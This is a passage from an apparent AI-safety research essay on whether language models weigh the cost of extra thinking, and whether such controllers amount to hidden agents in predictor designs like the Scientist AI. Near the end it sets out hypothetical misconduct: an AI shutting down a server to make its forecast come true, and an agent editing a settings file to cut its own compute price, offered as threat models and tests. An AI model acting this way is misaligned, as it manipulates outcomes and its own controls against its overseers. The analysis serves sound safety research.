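A pass can also show that a system's choices contain information about how much thinking would improve its score. Suppose the system has time for only one more computation, which would raise its expected score by b points. At a price of c points, it should compute if c is below b and stop if c is above b. The wrong choice loses the difference between b and c.

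Now suppose the system's regret is at most e points at every price. It would lose more than e points by computing at a price above b + e or by stopping at a price below b − e. So it must compute at every price below b − e and stop at every price above b + e, which puts its switching price within e of b.

For example, if b is 5 points, a system whose regret never exceeds half a point must have a switching price between 4.5 and 5.5.

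An experimenter can find the switching price by asking the system the same question at different prices, starting fresh each time. If the price could be anywhere from 0 to 100, testing the midpoint of the remaining range seven times narrows it to less than a point. But if the experimenter tests only a price of 3 and the system computes, the result shows only that b is at least 3 − e, which holds whether the benefit is 4 points or 40.

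Language models often give different responses to the same prompt, so the probability that a model computes may change gradually as the price changes, with no single switching price. Suppose a model computes half the time at a certain price. Its average loss there is half the difference between that price and b. If that loss is at most e, the price is within 2e of b.

This method is precise only if the regret is small compared with the benefit. In the running example, another step is worth 1.01 points after 16 steps, so a regret limit of 1 point would allow any switching price from about 0 to 2. Many controllers would meet that limit because payoffs vary little near their maximum. It is better to measure the switching price directly and compare it with a separate measurement of the benefit than to infer it from good scores.

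The switching price could match the benefit on one question by coincidence. The evidence is stronger if the switching price varies with the benefit across questions that look alike, because the system's choices must then depend on information about the benefit in each case.

Even a rule that sets the number of steps from the price can contain information about the benefit of each step. Suppose the rule is to take n = 10 ln(5/c) steps when each step has price c. This is equivalent to continuing after n steps if c is below 5e^(−0.1n), which is exactly the benefit of another step. An experimenter could therefore recover the whole benefit curve by varying the price and recording how many steps the system takes.

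### When several steps remain

With more than one step left, the system has a choice of plans. A plan can depend on what each step reveals, so it has an expected gain G and an expected number of steps N. At a price of c per step, it is worth following if G − cN is positive, or in other words if c is less than G/N. The ideal switching price is therefore the highest ratio of expected gain to expected number of steps:

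c* = max (G/N)

The maximum is over all plans that take at least one step. Below c*, at least one of these plans is worth following, and above it none is.

When the evidence counts in the share-price problem are 2 to 1, one plan is to draw one more piece of evidence, and then another only if the counts are tied. This plan gains 0.067 for an average of 1.33 pieces, or 0.05 per piece. No other plan gains more per piece, so the ideal switching price is 0.05.

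The switching price can also rise as work proceeds. Suppose the first nine steps on a question gain nothing and the tenth gains 60 points. At the start, the whole plan gains 60 points for ten steps, so the switching price is 6. After nine steps, only one step remains, so the switching price is 60. A controller is therefore behaving correctly if, at a price of 10, it skips the question at the start but finishes it after nine steps.

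Limiting regret to e still limits the error in the switching price. At a price c above c*, every plan takes at least one step and loses at least c − c* per step, so the system's switching price can be at most e above c*. If the system stops at a price c below c*, it gives up at least (c* − c)N, where N is the number of steps in the plan with the highest ratio, so its switching price can be at most e/N below c*. In the share-price example, a regret limit of 0.01 puts the switching price between 0.0425 and 0.06.

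Testers must measure regret from the state in which the system chooses. If that state arises on only one question in ten, an average regret of 0.5 points over all questions could mean a regret of 5 points in that state.

Economists use a closely related threshold in a problem called Pandora's box, which *The Gittins Index* (2025) traces to Weitzman. A person faces several closed boxes, each with an unknown prize and a cost of opening, and can open as many as she likes but keep only one prize. Each box has a Gittins index, which is the prize she would already need to have for the average gain from opening the box to equal its cost. Suppose a box costs 5 to open and contains 100 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. If she already has a prize of 75, opening the box gains her 0.2 × 25 = 5 on average, which equals the cost, so the box's index is 75. Equivalently, someone who already has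 75 has a switching price of 5 for that box.

*Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (2024) explains that the best policy is to keep opening the box with the highest index until a stopping rule is met. If the expected total cost is limited instead, the same kind of policy is optimal once every cost is multiplied by a suitable constant. That constant has the same role as the shadow price when several questions share one token budget.

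### What competent agents must encode

Two theorems extend this method of inferring information from an agent's choices so that it applies to whole environments. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked what an agent must have learned if it can achieve many different goals. They assumed an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can always observe the current state and can get from any state to any other. The agent has at least two actions, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. It receives goals with up to n parts to complete in order. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

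If n is more than 1, the agent's policy determines the probability P of every transition, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, if P is 0.5, an agent that succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent on goals with up to 101 parts must encode P to within 0.1.

The proof uses a choice much like a bet. The agent must take the same action in the same state n times, and it can aim for a certain outcome to occur either at most r times or more than r times. If the outcome has a 30% chance and n is 100, a good agent aims for more than r when r is 10 and for at most r when r is 50. It switches when r is about 30, which reveals the probability. The number r is like the price in a test of thinking, since the experimenter varies it until the agent's choice changes.

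Richens and colleagues also tried this in random environments with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed some goals completely, so they did not meet the theorem's conditions. The researchers could still recover the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem does not apply to myopic agents, which choose each action only for its immediate result. The researchers proved that the policy of an optimal myopic agent gives no useful limits on the transition probabilities, because the agent has to identify which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. A controller with one computation left is also myopic, but the experimenter can still infer the benefit from its switching price, because each choice compares the benefit with a price the experimenter knows.

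Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, considered changes in the environment instead of changes in the goal. Their agent makes a single decision, which doesn't affect the environment, but the best choice depends on the environment. The agent is told exactly what has changed and isn't retrained. If it chooses optimally after every change in a very large set, its choices are enough to work out which causes and effects influence its payoff, and all their probabilities, except in a negligible set of finely balanced cases. If its choices fall slightly short of optimal, they are enough to work out an approximate causal model, with errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall, called regret. They also proved the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to choose well after such changes.

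Changing the price or the stakes is like giving an agent a new goal, while making thinking less productive is like changing its environment. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. This matches a stored-benefit comparison, which adapts to new prices and stakes but not to a change in how productive thinking is.

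The comparison is only an analogy. Each computation changes what a system knows when it makes its next choice, but Richens and Everitt's theorems exclude decisions that affect the situation. Both theorems also require good performance across a much wider range of goals or changes than any price test has covered.

More importantly, both theorems are about the information in a policy, not how the agent produces its choices. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Richens and Everitt call the policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. The logarithmic rule is informationally equivalent to the benefit curve in the same sense, although it only converts a price into a number of steps. So even perfect switching prices do not prove that a system compares costs and benefits when it answers.

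*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the mechanism. It studies an agent that does not know which of several environments it is in and must work this out from experience. The paper proves that if two environments look the same at some point but require different actions there, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must usually be in a different memory state in each. For example, suppose the agent always reaches that point, the wrong action loses 10 points, and later rewards count almost as much as early ones. If the agent's average score in each environment is at most 1 point below the best possible, an observer who saw only its memory at that point could identify the environment at least 90% of the time.

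Similarly, if a system continues on fast questions but stops on slow ones that look the same, something in its internal state or in the text it has written must distinguish them. This could be an estimate of the benefit or a simple marker for "slow". To recover the details of an environment from memory, Yamin and colleagues must also assume that the memory contains enough information to predict how well each action would serve a range of other goals.

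### Does a threshold with the price in it count as a comparison?

In the running example, when the chance of a right answer is p, another step gains 10(1 − p) points. One controller calculates this gain and continues while it exceeds the price c. Another stops once p reaches 1 − c/10, which is 90% at a price of 1 and 80% at a price of 2. The two controllers always stop at the same point.

By the definitions of the four controllers, only the one that calculates the gain makes a comparison, because it estimates the benefit and compares that estimate with the current price. The other controller uses the price to set a required level of confidence, so it is a price-indexed rule whose budget is a level of confidence instead of a number of steps. Including the price in the threshold is not enough to make a comparison, because the system must also have the benefit as a separate quantity when it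 decides.

The controller that calculates the gain uses its confidence on the current question, but it also uses a factor of 10 stored from training. On a slow question with k = 0.02, another step at 60% confidence gains 0.8 points, which is less than a price of 1. Both controllers would still continue at that price because they assume the usual rate of progress.

For rules this simple, the distinction is little more than algebra. It matters more when the system faces a new kind of decision. A system that estimates the gain from each step can add up those gains to decide whether to pay a fee, or double them when the stakes double. A system that has only a required level of confidence for each price needs a new rule for each case. Passing many kinds of test is therefore evidence for a shared estimate of benefit, but a collection of separate rules could produce the same results, so researchers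 have to look inside the system to tell which it uses.

### Looking for the price and the benefit inside a network

Researchers can record and change a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, while it processes a prompt. To look for a representation of price, they could keep the question the same, vary the stated price and train a probe, a simple formula that predicts the price from the activations. To look for a representation of benefit, they could keep the price the same and vary how much the answer would improve with more thinking.

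Successful probes would show only that the network contains the information, so the researchers also need to alter one representation while leaving the prompt unchanged, and see whether the budget changes as predicted. The table gives the predictions for the running example if the system compares benefit with price. The last row instead gives the prediction for a signal that makes the system think longer whatever the price.

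| Change inside the network | Steps at a stated price of 1 | At 8 | At 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Double the represented price | 9.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Double the represented benefit | 23.0 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Increase a general signal to think longer | 23.0 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

At a price of 1, doubling the benefit and increasing the general signal have the same effect. High prices separate them, because even twice the benefit is not worth a price of 12. A fee to start thinking would also help separate them, because doubling the benefit should raise the highest fee the system will pay from 24 points to 67.

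Richens and colleagues warn that using such experiments to prove that an agent has a world model can be circular, because the experiments assume that the agent responds competently when someone alters its model. The problem is less serious here because the switching prices have already shown that the system's choices contain information about the benefit, and the intervention tests whether a particular internal quantity carries that information.

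No published study seems to have done this for the price of thinking, but several have looked for representations of reasoning length. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, studied open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They trained a probe on activations recorded just before a model began to reason about a mathematics problem. The probe predicted how many reasoning tokens the model would write, and its predictions correlated with the actual numbers at more than 0.8.

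The researchers then compared average activations for problems at five levels of difficulty. The activations shifted in almost exactly the same direction from the easiest level to each harder one, and further for harder problems. Adding a small amount of this shift to a model's activations made the model reason for longer. Subtracting it made the model reason less and usually made it less accurate, but did not change the length of its final answer. The shift worked at least partly through the marker that ends the reasoning, since adding the shift made the marker less likely and subtracting it made the marker more likely.

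This is good evidence that something in these models before they start to reason affects how long they will reason, but it is not yet evidence that they compare the costs and benefits of thinking. Sheng and colleagues did not vary the price of a token or look for a separate representation of price. A model that had learned a fixed rule of writing more when it recognised a difficult problem would give the same results.

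The direction that Sheng and colleagues found also seems to track a problem's difficulty more than the benefit of thinking longer about it. He, Zhou and colleagues found that more thinking may gain little on problems that are very easy or far too hard, so a representation of benefit should be largest at middling difficulty. The shift that Sheng and colleagues measured kept growing up to the hardest level, though their hardest problems may not have been hard enough for the benefit to fall. On the easiest mathematics problems and a set of general-knowledge questions, they could cut the reasoning considerably without reducing accuracy, so many of the tokens the models had been using did not help.

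Sheng and colleagues mainly tested Qwen models. *ThinkEdit* (2025) also found directions that control reasoning length in Qwen-based and Llama-based models, so the general finding is probably not specific to Qwen.

Being able to predict the length of a model's reasoning from its internal states is weak evidence that the model plans. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found that these states usually contain information about only the next few tokens of reasoning. When the researchers used the states to guess upcoming tokens, the correct token was among the top five guesses more than half the time for the next two positions. Longer-range prediction worked only on tasks with a regular structure. In one of these tasks, the length of the reasoning is roughly proportional to the length of the input, so a probe can predict the reasoning's length without finding any plan. On commonsense questions,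 the initial states did not contain a precise plan for the whole chain of reasoning.

Both findings could be true, since a model may start with a rough tendency to write more or less without having planned what to write. To check what a length probe detects, researchers could compare problems with the same input length and difficulty but different benefits from further thinking. They could also give the model the same problem at different stated prices of computation. If the model compares costs and benefits, a higher price should reduce the length the probe predicts but leave any representation of the benefit unchanged.

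The small Transformers that Li and colleagues trained on the label game might be a good place to start. The highest price in their training was 16, and it is still unclear whether they represented higher prices incorrectly or had only learned which decisions suited the prices used in training. If researchers found an internal representation of price that hardly changed between 16 and 32, they could increase it directly while keeping the stated price at 32. If the networks then stopped buying at the right point, an incorrect representation of price would be the better explanation.

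## Would a controller that passes be an agent?

Suppose a language model passes every test described so far, and researchers also find separate representations of price and benefit inside it. Its controller then chooses computations for their expected consequences. On many accounts, choosing acts this way is the core of agency. If those accounts are right, a network built only to make inferences may contain a small agent whose acts are steps of thinking.

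### A predictor that must decide when to stop

This conclusion would be awkward for the Scientist AI, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes as a way to achieve safety without agency. Its world model generates theories to explain data, and its inference machine, a neural network, estimates the probability of an answer to a question. If a user asked how likely a drug is to damage the liver, or how likely another AI system's proposed action is to cause harm, the Scientist AI would give a probability without preferring any outcome.

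A network's immediate answers are often incoherent, so Bengio and colleagues suggest letting the inference machine think for a variable time. They would train it to find short explanations that reduce the uncertainty in its prediction. Much like a length penalty, this objective balances reduced uncertainty against explanation length, and it is just as unclear whether the trained network makes that comparison itself.

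*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the design further. A component called the Explainer proposes statements that bear on a question, the Predictor estimates whether they are true, and the system averages over several sets of these statements. The paper describes the Explainer as a device for computational efficiency, but something still has to determine how many sets to sample.

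The main concern in the 2026 paper is "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified. To prevent it, the paper proposes training the Predictor on a fixed dataset, without rewarding it for the effects of its answers on the world. A charge for each step of thinking would not break that rule, because the charge depends on how the system reached an answer, not on the answer's effects. It might break another of the paper's requirements, that the training objective be lowest only at the correct probabilities, because a slightly less accurate answer reached with fewer steps can score better.

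The 2025 paper also argues that scarce computation makes hidden agents less likely. The inference network never has enough computation, so planning a takeover would make its predictions less precise somewhere else. This is a reasonable argument against a scheming agent, but not against a controller that stops computing at the right time. Such a controller saves computation, so scarcity favours it, though only weakly when a cruder rule does almost as well.

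Bengio and colleagues (2026) concede that they cannot fully rule out an optimiser hidden in the Predictor's weights, but they argue that a dangerous one is improbable because the harms they consider would require many coordinated errors, and nothing in training selects for those. Their theorem says that the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, at any one level of the training objective. The second is the most that training can multiply such a share. The proof is short given that these numbers exist, but they argue only informally that the numbers are small. The theorem also covers only harm, so a Predictor that isn't dangerous could still contain a controller that weighs the cost of its own thinking.

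### Does adapting to a price make the controller an agent?

The argument needs a controller that compares the costs and benefits of thinking when it answers, and passing the test is not enough to show that a controller does this. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, a trained model that reads a new price and then thinks for a suitable time is an agent with respect to that price, because it has adapted to a change in the effects of its steps. Hamrick and colleagues' manager had to be retrained at each price, so it is not an agent under this definition, although the manager and its training process together are.

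The formal definition also requires the adaptation to stop once the decision no longer has any effect, which would expose some price-indexed rules. An experimenter could apply this idea by charging for exactly 20 steps at the stated price, however many the system takes. Extra steps would then be free, so a controller that compares costs and benefits should think up to its limit at every price. The straight-line rule would still halve its steps when the price rose from 1 to 2, because it responds to the number in the prompt whether or not its steps affect the charge.

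A second test from the same paper separates what an agent values in itself from what it values as a means. The mouse adjusts to the ice only because its position affects whether it gets the cheese, so it would stop adjusting if position no longer mattered. For a language model, the experimenter could record a charge for every step but tell the model that the charge won't be deducted from its score. A controller that values only the score should then ignore the price. If it understands the instruction and still economises, it may have come to value saving computation in itself, perhaps through a length penalty in training, and this would be a small case of implicit agency.

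Whether a system is an agent on this definition also depends on which variables the observer includes in the model. If the model includes the price, the number of steps and the score, then the number of steps is a decision and the score is its objective. If the model includes only the question, the answer and events in the world, it leaves out the number of steps and may contain no agent. A system could therefore be an agent only with respect to how long it thinks.

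*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) builds on this definition but makes agency a matter of degree. Agency requires actions directed at an objective, a model of how actions lead to outcomes, and behaviour that adapts when that relationship changes. On the paper's scale, a language model falls between a thermostat and a person. It has learned associations between prompts and responses and adapts to its context, while a person can imagine alternatives and revise a whole way of learning.

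On this account, a price-indexed rule falls short of agency even if it responds perfectly to every price, because it has no model of what a step achieves. A controller that compares costs and benefits has such a model, though it may predict only the expected score after more thinking. Miehling and colleagues also distinguish freedom to choose the means to a goal from freedom to choose the goal. The controller has a little freedom to choose its means, but passing a price test is no evidence that it can choose its goal.

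### Why this may matter very little

If weighing the cost of computation is enough to make something an agent, then Russell and Wefald's 1989 Othello program was an agent. Nobody had reason to fear what it might do outside the game, because its computations could change only which move it played.

The 2025 Scientist AI paper describes affordances (the range of available actions), goal-directedness and intelligence as three pillars of agency, each a matter of degree. Bengio and colleagues think a system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe. A stopping controller may be part of a very intelligent network, but its only affordances are to think further or answer.

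It is less clear whether the controller is goal-directed. The paper defines a goal-directed system as one that prefers some outcomes in its environment to others, all else being equal. According to the paper, an ordinary classifier has no such preference, but one trained to give a class double weight does. A price per step is much the same kind of arbitrary weight, since a designer could as easily have chosen 2 points as 1. But the number of steps is hardly an outcome in the environment, unless we count the computer as part of the environment.

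The controller's horizon may also be very short. If it follows the one-step rule, the theorem on myopic agents gives no reason to think it needs a model of the world. Even a controller that plans a whole course of thinking can stop planning when it answers. The systems described in both Scientist AI papers would keep no memory between questions, so the controller could not carry a plan from one question to the next.

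### How the habit could spread

A controller that passes could be a concern because the network may not have a separate mechanism for weighing the points charged for thinking. If it can judge whether ten more steps are worth 10 points, it can perhaps judge whether a database search or an hour on another computer is worth 10 points too. This would be useful, and developers train agents to do it. It becomes a problem when an action improves the score by changing what the system has to predict.

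Suppose a system must forecast whether a server will be running at noon, and a right answer earns 100 points. Its current forecast has a 70% chance of being right. Ten more steps would raise that to 85% and deduct 10 points, for a net gain of 5. A command that shuts the server down would deduct 5 points and make "no" certain to be right, for a net gain of 25. A controller that ranks every available action by expected score after deductions will choose the command. The 2025 paper warns more generally that an AI seeking long-term accuracy might benefit from making the world more predictable.

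Training on a fixed dataset removes the reward for such behaviour, because the right answer is already on record and no command can alter it. So Bengio and colleagues say that success for any learned component that chooses tools should mean improving the training objective, not causing an effect in the world. This rule is sensible, but it governs only what training rewards. A controller trained under it might learn to choose whatever improves its estimate, or whatever raises its expected accuracy. Both lead to the same choices until the system gets a tool that can change the answer.

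Inspecting the parts separately could miss the problem. Kenton and colleagues discuss a reinforcement learning system in which an actor follows the advice of a critic, and the critic tries only to predict rewards accurately. A plausible diagram with the critic as the only agent wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence the reward, when the actor and critic together are. Similarly, a predictor that only estimates probabilities and a controller that uses computation only to improve accuracy might together try to influence outcomes, even if neither does so alone.

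### Evidence that would bear on it

One useful test is whether the controller will spend points now to lower the price of later thinking. In the running example, halving the price of a step from 1 to 0.5 is worth 9.6 points per question. Suppose the controller can get this reduction for 20 points before it starts, and its score is the total over several questions. The reduction gains 19.2 points over two questions and 28.8 over three, so the controller should take it only if there are at least three questions. The number of questions at which it starts taking the reduction shows how far ahead it looks.

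Paying in that case is just doing the task well. It would be more worrying if the system also paid when the prompt says that only the current question counts. The reduction is then worth 9.6 points, so a system that still pays 20 is giving up points to have cheaper computation later. The experimenter would first need to rule out bad arithmetic, for example by having the system decide on the same purchase for a fictional worker.

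The other test is whether the system acts to change the price. An experimenter could give an agent a task on an isolated computer, with the price of a step stored in a settings file that the agent can edit but has not been told to. Cutting the price from 1 to 0.1 would raise the best payoff by 21.2 points. The experimenter could then charge points for editing the file. An agent that edits it when the charge is 15 but not when it is 25 is weighing the charge against the gain from a lower price. A second file that looks similar but has no effect on the price would serve as a control, since an agent that edits both may just be tidying up.

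No published study seems to have run either test on the cost of thinking. AllocBench, in which agents can build reusable tools, comes close to the first, but the savings come on later tasks. A controller that failed both tests, even when large gains were available, would look much more like the Othello program than like a system that aims to change its surroundings. The result would hold only for the actions available in the tests, and a model that recognised the test might behave differently elsewhere.

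### A fixed rule is not safe for being simple

As the 2025 paper points out, a user can turn a pure predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to reach a goal, carrying out the answers and feeding back the results. This works however the predictor determines when to stop thinking, so it would be a mistake to conclude that developers should prefer systems that cannot judge whether more thinking is worthwhile.

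A fixed rule can also do harm without any goal. Suppose the system checks whether another AI's actions are safe, and a correct judgement is worth 10,000 points instead of 100. With the usual benefit curve and a price of 1, the best budget is 62.1 steps, which leaves a 0.1% chance of error, while a rule that always takes 16.1 steps leaves a 10% chance.

Such errors may also occur together. To illustrate how rare a dangerous Predictor should be, Bengio and colleagues imagine a safety check on a mental-health chatbot that would have to fail 100 times for each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10^−20,000. The paper's argument does not rely on independence. But a single habit of stopping early on difficult safety questions could produce thousands of these errors, even without a hidden aim.

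A controller that compares costs and benefits may be easier to direct. Its operator can make it think longer about the next question by stating higher stakes or a lower price, whereas changing a fixed rule's behavior requires retraining or an outside override. But the wrong person could also raise the price to cut its thinking short. In the safety-check example, at any price above 500 points per step, the controller's best choice is to answer at once, with an even chance of being wrong. The price would have to come from a source that neither the user nor the AI under inspection could alter.

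Developers could also take the decision out of the network. The 2026 design requires that any selection outside the Predictor follow explicit criteria that people can audit. For instance, a short program that anyone could read and change might stop sampling explanations once ten more move the average probability by less than one percentage point. The Explainer would still determine where each explanation ends, so it would be worth testing whether the length of explanations changes with the price of computation.
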